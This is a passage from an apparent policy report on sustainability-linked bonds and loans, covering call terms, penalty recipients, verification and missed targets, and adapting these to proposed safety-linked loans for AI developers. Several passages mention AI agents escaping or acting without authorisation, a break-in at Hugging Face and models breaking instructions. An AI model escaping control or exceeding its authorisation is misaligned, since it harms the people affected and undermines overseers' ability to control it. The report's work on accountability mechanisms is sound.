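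Forvia probably did not repay early to avoid the step-up. The step-up was only 25 bp, whereas the new notes yielded 5.20%, about two percentage points less than the old coupon. Forvia said that it wanted to improve its debt profile and reduce its gross debt. In September 2025 it also bought back part of two bonds due in 2027 (Forvia, 2025). It retired €500 million of its €890 million of ordinary notes, but only €200 million of its €900 million of sustainability-linked notes. A company trying to escape its targets would probably have bought back more of the sustainability-linked notes than of the ordinary ones.

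### Terms that keep the penalty in place

The simplest remedy is to test the target before the issuer can call the bond. ELFA's *High Yield Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2023), a guide from an association of European investors in high-yield debt, recommends this. If the issuer can call the bond before the test, it recommends a call price that assumes the target was missed. ICMA helped write the guide, but ICMA's own principles do not specify when a test must take place. Their checklist for issuers includes disclosing the call dates and the price of redeeming the bond with a target unmet or untested.

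Several tests make a long-dated target harder to ignore. Suppose the company can test the €500 million bond's target only in year 9. A single 25 bp step-up would then cost at most €1.25 million. With two step-ups of 12.5 bp, one for an interim target in year 4 and one for the final target, missing both would cost €4.375 million. The interim target needs its own step-up because, as Latham & Watkins notes, missing an ordinary interim milestone costs the issuer nothing. More tests also require more verification, and Reorg (2023), a credit research firm, cites the cost of verification as a reason why few high-yield bonds are tested every year.

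The parties can also carry the step-up into the call price. *Dude, Where's My Coupon Step-Up?* (Holian, 2021) explains that some bonds do this automatically because they set the call premium as a share of the coupon. The effect is small. If the premium is half the coupon, a 25 bp step-up adds 12.5 bp, and even that disappears once the issuer can repay at face value. The wording of make-whole clauses also needs checking. Free Writings (2023), a capital markets law site, cites a review of 14 sustainability-linked bonds in which six left unclear whether the make-whole calculation used the higher rate.

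A redemption premium is a separate charge that the issuer owes when it repays the bond after missing the target. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that issuers of these bonds could not avoid the charge by calling early, because they owed it whether the call came before or after the test. According to Reorg, 67% of European high-yield sustainability-linked bonds in 2021 and 2022 had both a premium and a step-up. Fewer than half of the five sold in the first half of 2023 had both. Those without a premium allowed only make-whole calls until the last three months, so their investors lost little.

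The table compares these terms for the €500 million bond, assuming the company misses its test at the end of year 6 and immediately calls the bond. It leaves out the ordinary call premium, which the company would owe either way.

| Term in the contract | Cost of the miss |
|---|---|
| Call at face value, no fee | Nothing |
| Call premium of half the coupon | €0.625m |
| Average call fee of 15.4 bp | €0.77m |
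| Redemption premium of 30 bp | €1.5m |
| All remaining step-ups payable on the call | €5m |

Only the last of these preserves the full penalty, and ELFA suggests it as one option. Investors have asked for less. Sustainable Investor's *Investors Call Out Issuers on Gaming the Greenium* reports a survey of more than 170 European credit investors, half of whom thought an issuer that calls a bond before its test should pay 50%, apparently of the coupon, plus the step-up. The sustainability-linked part of that payment would be a single year's step-up, or €1.25 million here.

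An issuer that must pay the penalty when it calls a bond early can still avoid it by buying the bonds back another way. Itelyum, an Italian waste company, sold a bond in 2021 with no step-up but a redemption premium of 30 bp for each of two targets it missed. Holian points out that Itelyum could avoid the premium by buying the bonds in the market or by making a tender offer, as Forvia did, in which holders choose whether to sell. Sellers would receive some compensation if the price reflected a possible penalty. But if the company knew it would miss and investors put the chance at 30%, it could avoid a €5 million penalty by paying about €1.5 million.

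A bond from an AI developer may well need these protections. KBRA rates Anthropic just below investment grade, so its first bonds could have high-yield call dates, and a company that expects a better rating has every reason to refinance. The case for late tests is weaker than it is for emissions. A developer can change how long outside evaluators test a model, or how fast it shuts down an escaped agent, within a year, and a safety measure chosen today may mean little in year 9. The parties could therefore test every year and add a clause such as this:

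> If the developer repays or buys back any notes before maturity, it pays their holders all remaining step-ups from any test it has already missed. It also pays the step-ups for each future test, unless an evaluator the noteholders accept certifies that the developer meets that test's target on the day of repayment.

The certificate protects a developer that is on track and wants cheaper debt. Even without a certificate, the clause would rarely block an ordinary refinancing. On $1 billion of notes with three years left, a 25 bp step-up comes to $7.5 million, while a new coupon one percentage point lower would save $30 million.

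## Deciding who receives the penalty

That clause pays every step-up to the noteholders, as most sustainability-linked bonds do. An investor who bought the bond to help cut emissions therefore earns more if the company fails to cut them. IPE (2025) reports that many responsible investors have avoided sustainability-linked bonds for this reason.

### How L&Q's investors gained from a missed target

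L&Q, a large non-profit landlord in England, sold a £300 million bond in January 2022 with a coupon of 2%, maturing in March 2032 (L&Q, 2022). It tied the bond to three targets, covering its emissions, the energy efficiency of its homes and the building of affordable housing. Missing one or more would add 12.5 bp, according to Estates Gazette's *L&Q issues first housing association sustainability-linked bond*.

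In September 2024 L&Q announced that it had met two of its three targets but missed the third, a 20% cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions from a 2020 baseline. Bloomberg's *L&Q Incurs Penalty on $400 Million of Bonds as ESG Target Missed* (2024) reports that L&Q partly blamed a pause in buying renewable electricity after prices soared in 2022. Inside Housing's *L&Q sees interest rate rise on £300m bond after missing ESG target* puts its emissions at 33,810 tonnes, 3% above the target. The coupon rose to 2.125% on September 30. The increase costs L&Q £375,000 a year, or about £2.8 million by maturity, which could otherwise have gone towards insulating homes.

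The announcement pushed up the bond's price relative to L&Q's other debt. At a 5% discount rate, the extra coupons were worth about 77p per £100 of bonds, roughly the most the news should have added to the price. But L&Q had already warned in March that it would probably miss, and prices had not reacted, according to Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank. A trader who understood the warning could have bought in the spring and profited in the autumn without caring about L&Q's emissions. Enel's bonds also barely moved when Richardson's institute signalled a likely miss. When Enel confirmed the miss in 2024, the affected bonds outperformed its others by an average of 0.59%, according to IPE.

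### Why some investors defend the step-up

A bondholder that gains when the issuer misses a target has little power to cause the miss. But it can press for a demanding target and a strict reading of the results, which helps anyone who wants the penalty to work. In Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition*, Michaël Soued of Ostrum Asset Management describes the recent misses as an opportunity for impact investors who want both financial returns and accountability.

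Others defend the step-up as compensation for holding riskier bonds, since a company that misses its targets may face new regulation or investors may sell its debt. L&Q's step-up would roughly offset a 12.5 bp rise in the yield that investors demand. If missing the targets raised that yield by more, bondholders would lose money overall.

Richardson calls the step-up "just a hedge", meaning an investment that pays out when others do badly. Whether it hedges climate risk is uncertain in theory. If emissions lead to costly climate disasters, step-ups pay investors when they need the money. But companies also emit more when the economy is booming, and step-ups then pay investors who are already doing well.

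The excess that Feldhütter and colleagues found in the price investors paid for possible step-ups came mainly from bonds with at least one target unrelated to emissions. Assuming companies tried harder than before to meet their targets, the excess was 85 cents per $100 of face value for those bonds. For bonds with only emissions targets, it was 14 cents and not statistically significant. Investors may therefore value step-ups as protection against some risk, but the evidence that it is climate risk is weak.

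### Payments that bypass investors

Some issuers pay the penalty to someone other than the bondholders. Of the 722 bonds in Feldhütter and colleagues' data, 62 require a donation or the purchase of carbon offsets, but these account for only 4% of the money raised. The practice was more common among the 215 bonds in CMS's *Impacts on the characteristics of the financing* (2025), where almost a quarter provided for payment to a third party, such as a charity, and more than a tenth for the purchase of carbon credits, especially in Japan.

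The usual penalty in Japan is a single payment of 0.1% of the amount borrowed, going by the terms in Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Domestic Issuance List of Sustainability Linked Bond*. That is less than five months of a 25 bp step-up. The cosmetics company Shiseido, for example, borrowed ¥20 billion in 2022 and would donate ¥20 million if it missed both of its targets, or half that if it missed one. It would choose the recipient on or after the test date. Other issuers have gone further from the standard form:

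- JTEKT, a car-parts maker, would buy emission credits or green power certificates worth 0.25% of its bond.
- Shiga Prefecture, a local government, would pay 0.1% into a fund that it set up itself to finance emissions cuts.
- Fuyo General Lease adjusts its directors' pay according to the results on one of its bonds.

The choice of recipient affects more than who ends up with the money.

| Consequence of the result | Holder's reason to check | Effect on the issuer's borrowing cost |
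|---|---|---|
| Investors receive a higher coupon after a miss | More income if the issuer missed | Lower, if investors pay for the possible step-up |
| The issuer donates after a miss | Principle or reputation only | Lower by the label premium at most |
| The issuer buys credits after a miss | Principle or reputation only | Lower by the label premium at most |
| The issuer pays into its own fund after a miss | Principle or reputation only | Lower by the label premium at most |
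| Investors receive a lower coupon after success | Less income if the issuer succeeded | Higher at first, because investors may lose income |

A step-up gives even a small holder some reason to check the result, though not much. A fund with £10 million of L&Q's bonds would gain £12,500 a year from a step-up. If the penalty is a donation instead, the fund gains nothing, so the contract has to make the issuer prove its own success. Ebara, a Japanese pump maker, must pay if nobody can confirm that it met its target, and Nippon Thompson, which makes bearings, must pay if it does not receive a verified report in time.

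The issuer may also be able to use the credits or certificates it buys as a penalty. General Mills cut its reported emissions largely by buying renewable energy certificates, so a company required to buy them as a penalty could end up buying something it already wanted. AI has no equivalent market where a developer could make up for an unsafe release by buying safety from someone else.

Donating the penalty also changes the price of the bond. GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* argues that investors would accept lower yields in return for large step-ups and demanding targets. They have no reason to accept lower yields if the step-up goes to charity. On the €500 million bond with a 30% chance of missing its target, the issuer would lose the 3 bp discount that offsets its expected penalty.

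Issuers therefore have a reason to keep donations small. On a five-year €500 million bond, a donation of 0.1% of the principal costs €500,000. Researchers estimated a label premium of 1.9 bp from bonds of this type, which would save the issuer €475,000 over the five years, so an issuer that missed its target could almost break even.

### Accounting and tax

Feldhütter and colleagues report that issuers often give two reasons for choosing donations, the perverse incentive and the possibility that investors will have to account for a bond with a variable coupon as a derivative. International accounting rules let a bank or insurer carry a bond at a steady book value only if the bond pays nothing but principal and interest. Otherwise the holder must regularly revalue it at its market price, which makes reported profits less stable. A donation avoids this problem because it does not change what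 the holder is paid.

This reason has weakened since the International Accounting Standards Board amended the rules in 2024. From 2026, a bond with sustainability-linked payments can keep the simpler treatment if those payments do not make its cash flows significantly different from an ordinary bond's. A 25 bp step-up would probably qualify, but a 200 bp one might not.

The tax effects depend on the country and the wording of the contract. A company can usually deduct interest from its taxable profit, within limits, but a payment to charity may fall under separate rules that cap the deduction. At the US federal rate of 21%, a fully deductible penalty of $1 million costs a profitable company $790,000 after tax. A loss-making developer gets no immediate tax saving from either kind of payment. If the lenders collect the money and pass it on, they may have to count it as income, so it is simpler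 for the borrower to pay the recipient directly.

### Rewards and charity clauses in loans

A step-down rewards the issuer for success, but it creates the same perverse incentive as a step-up. Investors earn an extra 0.25 percentage points from a miss whether the coupon starts at 2.5% and falls to 2.25% if the issuer meets its target, or starts at 2.25% and rises to 2.5% if it doesn't. Only 8 of the 722 bonds that Feldhütter and colleagues studied relied on step-downs alone, and CMS found none in the public market.

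Lenders are more willing to offer discounts than to charge penalties. *Responsible Capital*, a review by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright of loans it had advised on, covers 38 loans with margin adjustments. In 19 of them the margin could only fall, in 18 it could move either way, and in one it could only rise. Two-way adjustments were standard in Europe, while most loans in Asia-Pacific offered only a discount. A borrower with a discount-only loan pays no more than the ordinary margin, however badly it performs against its targets.

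When the margin can rise, some banks worry about being seen to profit from a borrower's poor conduct. Some contracts send the extra interest to charity, but lenders then have to check that the charity does good work and spends the money as agreed. Other contracts have the borrower set the money aside for a green project, which lenders must also monitor. Clifford Chance's *Sustainability Linked Bonds making sense of SLBs KPIs and SPTs* (2020) describes loans that use a dedicated account for this purpose. The borrower still controls the money, so this may cost it nothing if it planned to fund such a project anyway. In other cases the lenders keep the extra interest.

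Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023) calls the charitable version a "pay-away" and suggests that it remains uncommon because the parties struggle to agree on a cause. The contract typically sends the benefit of either adjustment to charity, including the borrower's discount. The table applies this to a $100 million loan with a 1% margin and a ratchet of 5 bp in each direction.

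| | Borrower pays | Bank keeps | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratchet, target met | $950,000 | $950,000 | Nothing |
| Ordinary ratchet, target missed | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 | Nothing |
| Pay-away, target met | $1,000,000 | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Pay-away, target missed | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

The pay-away halves the borrower's incentive to meet the target, from $100,000 to $50,000, and the bank still earns $50,000 more if the borrower misses it. The charity receives the same amount in either case. To remove the bank's financial interest in a miss, the contract should fix the bank's margin at 1% and send only the increase to charity.

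### Who could receive an AI developer's penalty

A 25 bp penalty on a $1 billion loan comes to $2.5 million a year, which the drafter could direct to the lenders or to one of three kinds of outside body.

| Recipient | Reason to claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Extra interest | They profit from unsafe conduct |
| Independent safety body | Money for its work | It may come to depend on developers |
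| Incident victims' fund | Compensation for members | Many misses have no identifiable victim |
| Public regulator | Public duty | Accepting the money could complicate enforcement |

Lenders have the clearest right to the money because they signed the contract. They also have a case for compensation, since a safety failure can make the loan riskier by causing lawsuits and product delays. But this justifies paying them only for their own added risk, not for harm to the public. Banks that hope for more business from the developer may also be slow to claim the penalty.

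A safety research group would have a stronger reason to pursue the money, but it could not also judge the result. If METR certified a developer's performance and received any penalty payment, it would earn more by finding a failure. A group that relied on such payments might also hesitate to criticise the developer, especially if the developer could choose a different recipient next time.

A victims' fund fits a KPI that counts break-ins, because organisations such as Hugging Face would have suffered a loss. It fits a KPI for outside testing less well, because a developer can skip the tests without harming anyone that year. The contract should state that the payment does not settle or reduce any victim's claim. Otherwise, a developer facing a much larger lawsuit could argue that a share of the $2.5 million had already compensated the victim.

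A regulator may need legal authority to accept the penalty, and it would be receiving private payments from a company it might have to prosecute. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' conduct. If the state had already received a penalty under a loan, OpenAI could have argued that it had paid for the same failure.

None of these outside bodies would automatically be able to sue for the money. Courts in England and the US let an outsider enforce a contract only in limited cases, mainly where the parties meant the contract to benefit that outsider, and finance contracts often exclude such rights. English law also requires the contract to identify the outsider by name, class or description. If the issuer picks a charity after the test, as Shiseido would, no charity can show before it is picked that it is owed the money. The lenders could demand that the borrower pay the outside body, but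 they would lose nothing if it did not.

### Keeping the payment from passing as a gift

A developer that chose the recipient after missing a target could truthfully announce the penalty as a $2.5 million grant for safety research. If it had already planned the grant, the penalty would cost it nothing. Japanese issuers typically promise to disclose any donation along with their results, but a company can still publicise the gift more widely than the missed target. A developer could also name a foundation that it controls, a risk that Shiga Prefecture's arrangement illustrates.

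The drafter can combine recipients so that lenders still have a reason to check while most of the money goes elsewhere. The US False Claims Act does something similar by giving people who successfully sue on the government's behalf a share of the money recovered, generally between 15% and 30%. A safety-linked loan could contain this clause:

> If the developer misses a target, it pays 25 basis points a year on the loan. The lenders receive one fifth of the payment, and the rest goes to the fund named in this agreement, which is independent of the developer and the evaluator and may enforce this clause itself. The payment is in addition to any gift the developer has already planned or promised. Whenever the developer publicises the payment, it must state which target it missed.

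The lenders' share would be $500,000 a year, which they could pool to pay for their own checks. A lender that neglected those checks could forfeit its portion. The Chancery Lane Project's model clause, *Green or sustainability linked lending requirement*, similarly lets a borrower pay a lender a lower margin and give the difference to charity if the lender fails to meet an environmental requirement.

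The agreement should also bar lenders from waiving the fund's share without its consent. If the lenders were entitled to the whole $2.5 million, excusing a missed target would cost them that much. Under the split, it would cost them only $500,000, and the fund would lose the other $2 million.

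## Verifying the results

A lender that shares in the penalty still has to find out whether the developer missed its target. Sustainability-linked borrowers usually pay outside reviewers for a second-party opinion before the sale and assurance afterwards.

| | Second-party opinion | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the target well designed? | Is the reported figure right? |
| Timing | Once, before the sale | Every year until the last test |
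| Usual provider | Rating agency or ESG research firm | Auditor or sustainability consultant |
| Who pays | The issuer | The issuer |
| Under ICMA's principles | Recommended | Necessary |

### What a second-party opinion judges

Eco-Business' *‘Second-party opinions’* lists Sustainalytics, S&P Global Ratings, ISS-Corporate and Moody's as the four largest reviewers and describes their opinions as unregulated. In 2023, 80% of the sustainability bonds in the Climate Bonds Initiative's database had a second-party opinion, up from 69% a year earlier.

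Reviewers work mainly from what the issuer gives them. ISS-Corporate's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds & Loans Methodology* starts from the issuer's written plan for the bond or a questionnaire, then adds its public reports. Vigeo Eiris, a French reviewer that Moody's later absorbed, told Environmental Finance (2020) that it discussed a draft with the issuer's managers before finalising each opinion. Mitchell, Sigurjonsson and colleagues interviewed six European reviewers for *Information Asymmetries in the Green and Sustainable Bond Market* (2025) and found that reviewers know less than the issuer, and that information is unevenly spread within the issuer.

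Public Power Corporation, the Greek electricity company whose coupon rose in 2023, commissioned a typical opinion. Sustainalytics' *Second-Party Opinion Public Power Corporation Sustainability-Linked Bond Framework* (2021) rated the company's KPI, direct carbon dioxide emissions, "very strong", the highest of four grades. It called the target, a 40% cut between 2019 and 2022, "ambitious" but noted that it did not fully match a science-based path.

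The company's record gives mixed support to the rating of the target. Its emissions fell from 31.8 million tonnes in 2017 to 23.2 million in 2019, or about 4.3 million a year. The target required a slower cut in tonnes, about 3.1 million a year, but a slightly faster one in percentage terms, 15.7% a year compared with 14.7%. The target was not trivially easy, since the company cut its emissions by 36% and still missed it.

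Sustainalytics did not check the emissions figures, and its opinion left the company responsible for their accuracy. Figures in such opinions can be wrong, as in ISS ESG's opinion on General Mills, which gives the baseline as "747 metric tons", a thousandth of the true figure, in a passage taken from the company's own plan. The error did not affect the bond's terms, but an investor could not have relied on the opinion for the baseline.

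An opinion also describes the bond at only one point in time. A Sustainable Fitch analyst told Eco-Business that a reviewer would not necessarily withdraw its opinion if the issuer missed its target. Corrections can also come too late. In its opinion on a 2021 bond from Adani Electricity Mumbai, Vigeo Eiris stated that the company was not involved in coal or other fossil fuels. It corrected this after investors had bought the bond, blaming an administrative error, and kept its favourable conclusion.

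### Whether reviewers reject targets

Reviewers tend to express doubts through lower grades. Environmental Finance's *Quality is key to growth in sustainability-linked loans* (2024) is an interview with three Moody's analysts about the 199 opinions in their firm's portfolio. Every plan that included a sustainability-linked loan was in line with the loan market's principles. But only 42% of the plans for such loans alone received one of the top two of five quality scores, compared with 88% of plans for use-of-proceeds debt. About half of the loan plans fell short of best practice for letting outsiders measure and verify the KPI, often because it had no external benchmark.

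In CMS's study of 215 bonds, reviewers rated more than three-quarters of the targets "ambitious" or "very ambitious". InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working* reports that the Climate Bonds Initiative found more than 80% of 768 bonds out of line with global climate goals. Both findings can be true because a target can be hard for a particular company to meet and still fall short of the Paris Agreement, as Public Power Corporation's did.

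Neither CMS nor the Moody's analysts mention an opinion that rejected a target outright, and a former ratings analyst told Eco-Business that it was hard to find one that plainly criticised a KPI. Issuers pay for the opinions and can choose a more favourable reviewer. Published opinions are also a selected sample, because issuers can have proposed KPIs and targets assessed privately. Sustainalytics sells such an assessment, and an issuer that gets a poor result can improve its target or abandon the bond without investors learning of the criticism.

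A lender to an AI developer should therefore hire the reviewer itself, or at least ask for every draft and private assessment. It should also read the full review, not just the finding that the loan is "aligned". ISS ESG found General Mills' bond aligned even though it judged the KPI not material to the company's whole value chain. A reviewer of a safety-linked loan would have even less basis for judgment, since AI safety has few benchmarks like those that reviewers use for emissions.

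### Limited and reasonable assurance

Under ICMA's principles, a qualified outsider should verify the issuer's performance at least once a year until after the last test, and the issuer should publish the result. The LMA's *External Review Guidance for Green, Social, and Sustainability-Linked Loans* (2024) also treats verification after signing as mandatory, but a borrower may give the report only to its lenders. The verifier should be independent of the adviser that designed the loan.

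The verifier can give limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, it usually checks a sample of the data and reports that it found nothing to suggest the figures are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, it does more testing and affirms that the figures are fairly stated. Limited assurance is cheaper, and the LMA describes it as the most common standard. Public Power Corporation promised reasonable assurance.

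Suppose an AI developer's KPI is the time from an alert to an agent's shutdown. The developer logs 400 alerts in a year and records the wrong time for 20 of them. A verifier that checks 10 entries has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error, while one that checks 60 has about a 96% chance. Neither verifier would find an alert that the developer left out of the log. An emissions verifier can use an electricity supplier's invoices to help spot missing data, but an AI verifier would need the raw monitoring records or its own unannounced drills.

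Checks can also cost more than the loan's discount is worth. The Moody's analysts cite this as one reason sustainability-linked lending fell 19% in 2023, to $548 billion. On a $100 million loan with a 5 bp discount, the borrower saves $50,000 a year by meeting its targets. If outside verification and extra reporting cost $60,000, the borrower loses money even when it meets them. Testing an AI model takes specialists weeks, so a ratchet for an AI developer would need to be larger, or the lenders would need to share the cost.

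### Late reports and verifiers that resign

More than half of the bonds in CMS's study, a growing share, apply the penalty if the issuer fails to measure the KPI or publish the report, or if the verifier qualifies its conclusion.

If a verifier resigns and nobody replaces it in time, the effect is the same as a missing report. The penalty is then harsh if the verifier left because of a conflict of interest, but reasonable if it left because the company withheld data. US-listed companies must disclose when their financial auditor resigns and whether the two had disagreed. For a KPI verifier, lenders would need to write a similar duty into the contract.

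### What missing reports and assurance are worth

In *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq studied more than 800 bonds sold between 2019 and 2025 and found 419 cases in which an issuer missed a required annual report for the first time. This suggests that missed reports are common.

That count depends on a deadline the researchers chose. They could see whether an issuer had published a report for a given year but not when, so they allowed four months after the end of the financial year. General Mills had about ten months to deliver its certificate, so some of the 419 issuers may have complied with their contracts.

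Investors reacted weakly to missing reports and reviews. In one test, the yields of bonds with missing reports did not change significantly relative to those of other bonds. In another, yields rose by about 17 bp more if no outside review had appeared by the assumed deadline. On $500 million of new debt, 17 bp would cost an issuer $850,000 a year, but only if the increase lasted until it next borrowed. The second test explained only about 1% of the variation in yields, so a drafter should not count on investors to penalize an issuer for a missing report or review.

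Issuers that were behind on their targets were no more likely to miss a report, which could mean that most missing reports result from poor administration. But the test can include only issuers whose results became known, so it would leave out any issuer that hid a failure permanently.

Even when issuers report, the quality varies. S&P Global Ratings' *1,000 SPOs, A Sustainable Finance Milestone* (2026), which mostly covers green debt, found that reporting was improving but that issuers often explained their KPI calculations and baselines unevenly.

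There is limited evidence on the value of assurance. Long and colleagues found that enforceable terms mattered less to a bond's yield when an outsider had assured the results, so investors may treat the two as partial substitutes. The result is only marginally significant, and the measure of enforceability already includes whether the bond requires assurance. In the green bond market, *The value of external reviews in the secondary green bond market* (2022) found that a second-party opinion was a more effective signal to investors than verification or a green rating. If sustainability-linked investors behave the same way, borrowers have a stronger incentive to buy a favourable opinion than a thorough check of the figures.

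### Who could verify an AI developer's results

Emissions verifiers benefit from laws that require accurate figures. The EU's carbon market requires power companies to have an accredited verifier check their emissions every year, so Public Power Corporation's KPI relied on an existing system. The LMA notes that borrowers typically don't need to verify such information again for the loan. AI has no comparable system yet, but governments and developers are starting to build parts of one.

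The UK AI Security Institute tests developers' models and, as a government body, does not depend on developers' fees. Its study of agents acting without authorisation is the kind of measurement a KPI needs. But the institute serves the government and decides what to test and publish, so lenders could refer to its published results but could not count on having a result for each test date.

METR has already done work close to verification in its pilot risk assessment and its analysis of the Hugging Face incident. It could probably certify facts about its own access, such as how long it had to test a model. Asking it to decide whether a developer owes a penalty is riskier, because METR needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models. It might lose access after issuing an unfavourable certificate, and that access matters more to public safety than 25 bp on a loan.

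In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would match the commitment. OpenAI's pilot with four outside groups shows what such access can look like and how a developer can limit it. Neither promise gives lenders a right to see what the evaluators find.

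On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A developer could have the auditor it appoints under the accord check its loan KPIs too, but the loan agreement would have to require this.

Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028, so a five-year loan signed at the end of 2026 would reach at least its first annual test before those audits begin. Once they do, lenders would still have to check whether the audits cover their KPI, because an auditor checking legal compliance may never measure how long a developer took to stop an escaped agent. California's registry of AI auditors could help lenders find candidates, but being listed does not show that an auditor has had access to a particular developer's systems.

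### How AI checks compare with emissions assurance

| | Emissions | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Bills and meter readings, often with copies held by suppliers | Logs and unreleased models that the developer controls |
| Independence | The issuer pays, but the verifier should not have advised on the deal | The developer may pay, set the scope and restrict access |
| Standards | Established rules for both counting and checking | Evaluators largely design their own tests |
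| Liability | Professional rules and often insurance, with duties mainly to the client | Often no contract with the lenders |

A verifier's independence depends on what it is allowed to examine as well as on who pays it, as OpenAI's one-week limit on the outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident showed. A lender should therefore define the period and the systems that the verifier examines, and require the verifier to list anything the developer withheld.

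The gap in standards affects how a verifier can word its conclusion. An emissions verifier can follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for verifying non-financial information, and check the company's figures against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. An AI evaluator can confirm that a model broke its instructions in 8% of runs, but has no agreed standard for judging whether those runs represent actual use.

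Lenders may be unable to sue a verifier over a mistake, even when it is verifying emissions. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditor owed no duty to outside investors who had relied on its report to buy shares. Lenders can address this by having the verifier address its report to them and accept a duty of care. A small non-profit might refuse that duty or insist on a low cap on its liability. An accountancy firm is more likely to be insured, but less likely to know how to test an AI model.

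### What a lender could rely on now

Lenders could divide the work between two verifiers. An accountancy firm could check dates and documents, such as when a developer notified a victim or whether it published a promised risk report on time. A technical evaluator could certify how long it had access to a model, which version it tested and what it found. These facts are reliable because the verifier either observed them itself or can check them against outside records.

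A lender could not yet rely on a developer's own count of incidents or treat an outside test as proof that a model is safe. It should not count the September promises or the White House accord as protection unless the loan agreement repeats them as obligations to the lenders. For example, the lender could make access for outside evaluators a KPI and charge the developer more for withdrawing it.

The loan agreement could deal with the remaining gaps in a clause like this:

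The lenders choose the verifier, and the developer pays it. The verifier reports to both at the same time and lists any information it requested but did not receive. If the report is late, or the verifier cannot reach a conclusion because the developer withheld information, the higher margin applies until the lenders receive a satisfactory report. If the verifier resigns, it must tell the lenders why, and the developer has 60 days to hire a replacement that the lenders accept. The higher margin does not apply during those 60 days unless the verifier resigned because the developer withheld information.

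This charge grows with each month of delay, whereas one late certificate would have raised General Mills' coupon for the rest of the bond's life. The monthly charge is better suited to AI safety KPIs, because their first verifiers will probably miss some deadlines through no fault of the developer.

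## Missed targets and triggered step-ups

Once a verifier confirms that an issuer has missed its target, the issuer owes the penalty set in the contract. A miss is not a default, and Latham & Watkins notes that the step-up, or whatever payment replaces it, is the bondholders' only remedy.

### The record so far

No issuer missed a target until 2022. By May 2023 Latham & Watkins had counted three misses, caused by a downgraded ESG rating, a shortfall in renewable energy use and excess carbon emissions. PKN Orlen, a Polish refiner, paid step-ups on two bonds linked to its ESG rating, according to GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets*. The table lists the misses that have the most public detail, in order of test date.

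| Issuer | Test | Target | Result | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Power Corporation | 2022 | Cut direct emissions by 40% from 2019 | Cut of 36% | 50 bp on €775m | €3.9m a year |
| Enel | 2023 | 148 g of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh | 160 g | 25 bp on ten bonds | About €25m a year |
| L&Q | 2024 | Cut scope 1 and 2 emissions by 20% from 2020 | 3% above target | 12.5 bp on £300m | £375,000 a year |
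| Axpo | 2024 and 2025 | 1,500 MW, then 2,300 MW, of renewable capacity added since 2021 | Missed both | 15 to 34 bp on three bonds | About CHF3.84m |
| A2A | 2024 | 3 GW of renewable capacity | 2.6 GW | 25 bp | €250,000 a year per €100m |
| Accor | 2025 | Cut scope 1 and 2 emissions, and scope 3 emissions, by 15% from 2019 | Missed both | 12.5 bp for each target on €700m | €1.75m a year |
| Air France-KLM | 2025 | Cut jet fuel emissions per tonne-kilometre by 10% from 2019 | Missed | Redemption premium on €500m, 37.5 bp on another €500m | €7.5m in all |
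| Ampol | 2025 | Limit on refinery emissions | 3.5% above target | Repayment at 101% of face value | 1% of the principal |

Public Power Corporation blamed its missed target on the energy crisis, which led it to burn more lignite, a low-grade coal, to keep Greece supplied with electricity, according to S&P Global's *Higher costs loom for sustainability-linked bond issuers as deadlines approach* (2023). The step-up had cost the company close to €10 million by the time it repaid the bond in October 2025.

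Enel's miss was by far the most expensive. Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* lists ten bonds, worth €5.75 billion and $4.75 billion, tied to the same 2023 target. Emissions per kilowatt-hour rose from 214 grams in 2020 to 229 in 2022, so the company needed to cut 81 grams in one year to meet the target, and it cut 69. The extra interest comes to about €83 million over the remaining life of the bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

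Enel achieved part of its cut in emissions per kilowatt-hour by selling Russian power stations. IEEFA, an energy finance think tank, noted that the target stayed at 148 grams despite the sale. If the contract had required Enel to recalculate the target after the sale, the miss would have been larger.

Enel blamed its missed target on the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it might have avoided paying the step-up. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* (2023) describes a clause that let Enel change its baseline after an event outside its control, and argues that a regional war should qualify. Enel said in advance that it would not use the clause. It had strong reasons to protect investors' confidence in these bonds, since it had sold 30 of them worth $31.1 billion, almost four times as much as the next largest issuer, Chile. A company that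 depended less on this market might have changed its baseline. An AI developer could blame a missed target on a customer's instructions or an outside attack, so a safety-linked contract should state which outside events, if any, excuse a missed target.

Axpo, Switzerland's largest power producer, attributed its missed renewable capacity target to slow approvals, a shortage of skilled workers and geopolitical tension, according to Net Zero Investor's *Swiss energy producer Axpo misses SLB targets, triggers coupon step-up*. IPE reported a 34% shortfall. The target was demanding, since Axpo had 354 MW of renewable capacity in September 2021 and had promised to add more than four times that amount in three years.

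A few days can delay a penalty by a year, as with the Italian utility A2A. The higher rate on its bond starts with the first interest period after it publishes its sustainability statement. Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up* reports that the auditor's statement was dated March 31, 2025, while the bond's interest periods begin on March 16. The higher rate would therefore start only in March 2026, and investors would receive the first larger coupon a year later. If the auditor had signed off sixteen days earlier and A2A had published at once, the company would have owed an extra year of step-up. Drafters can prevent this delay by starting the higher rate on a fixed date.

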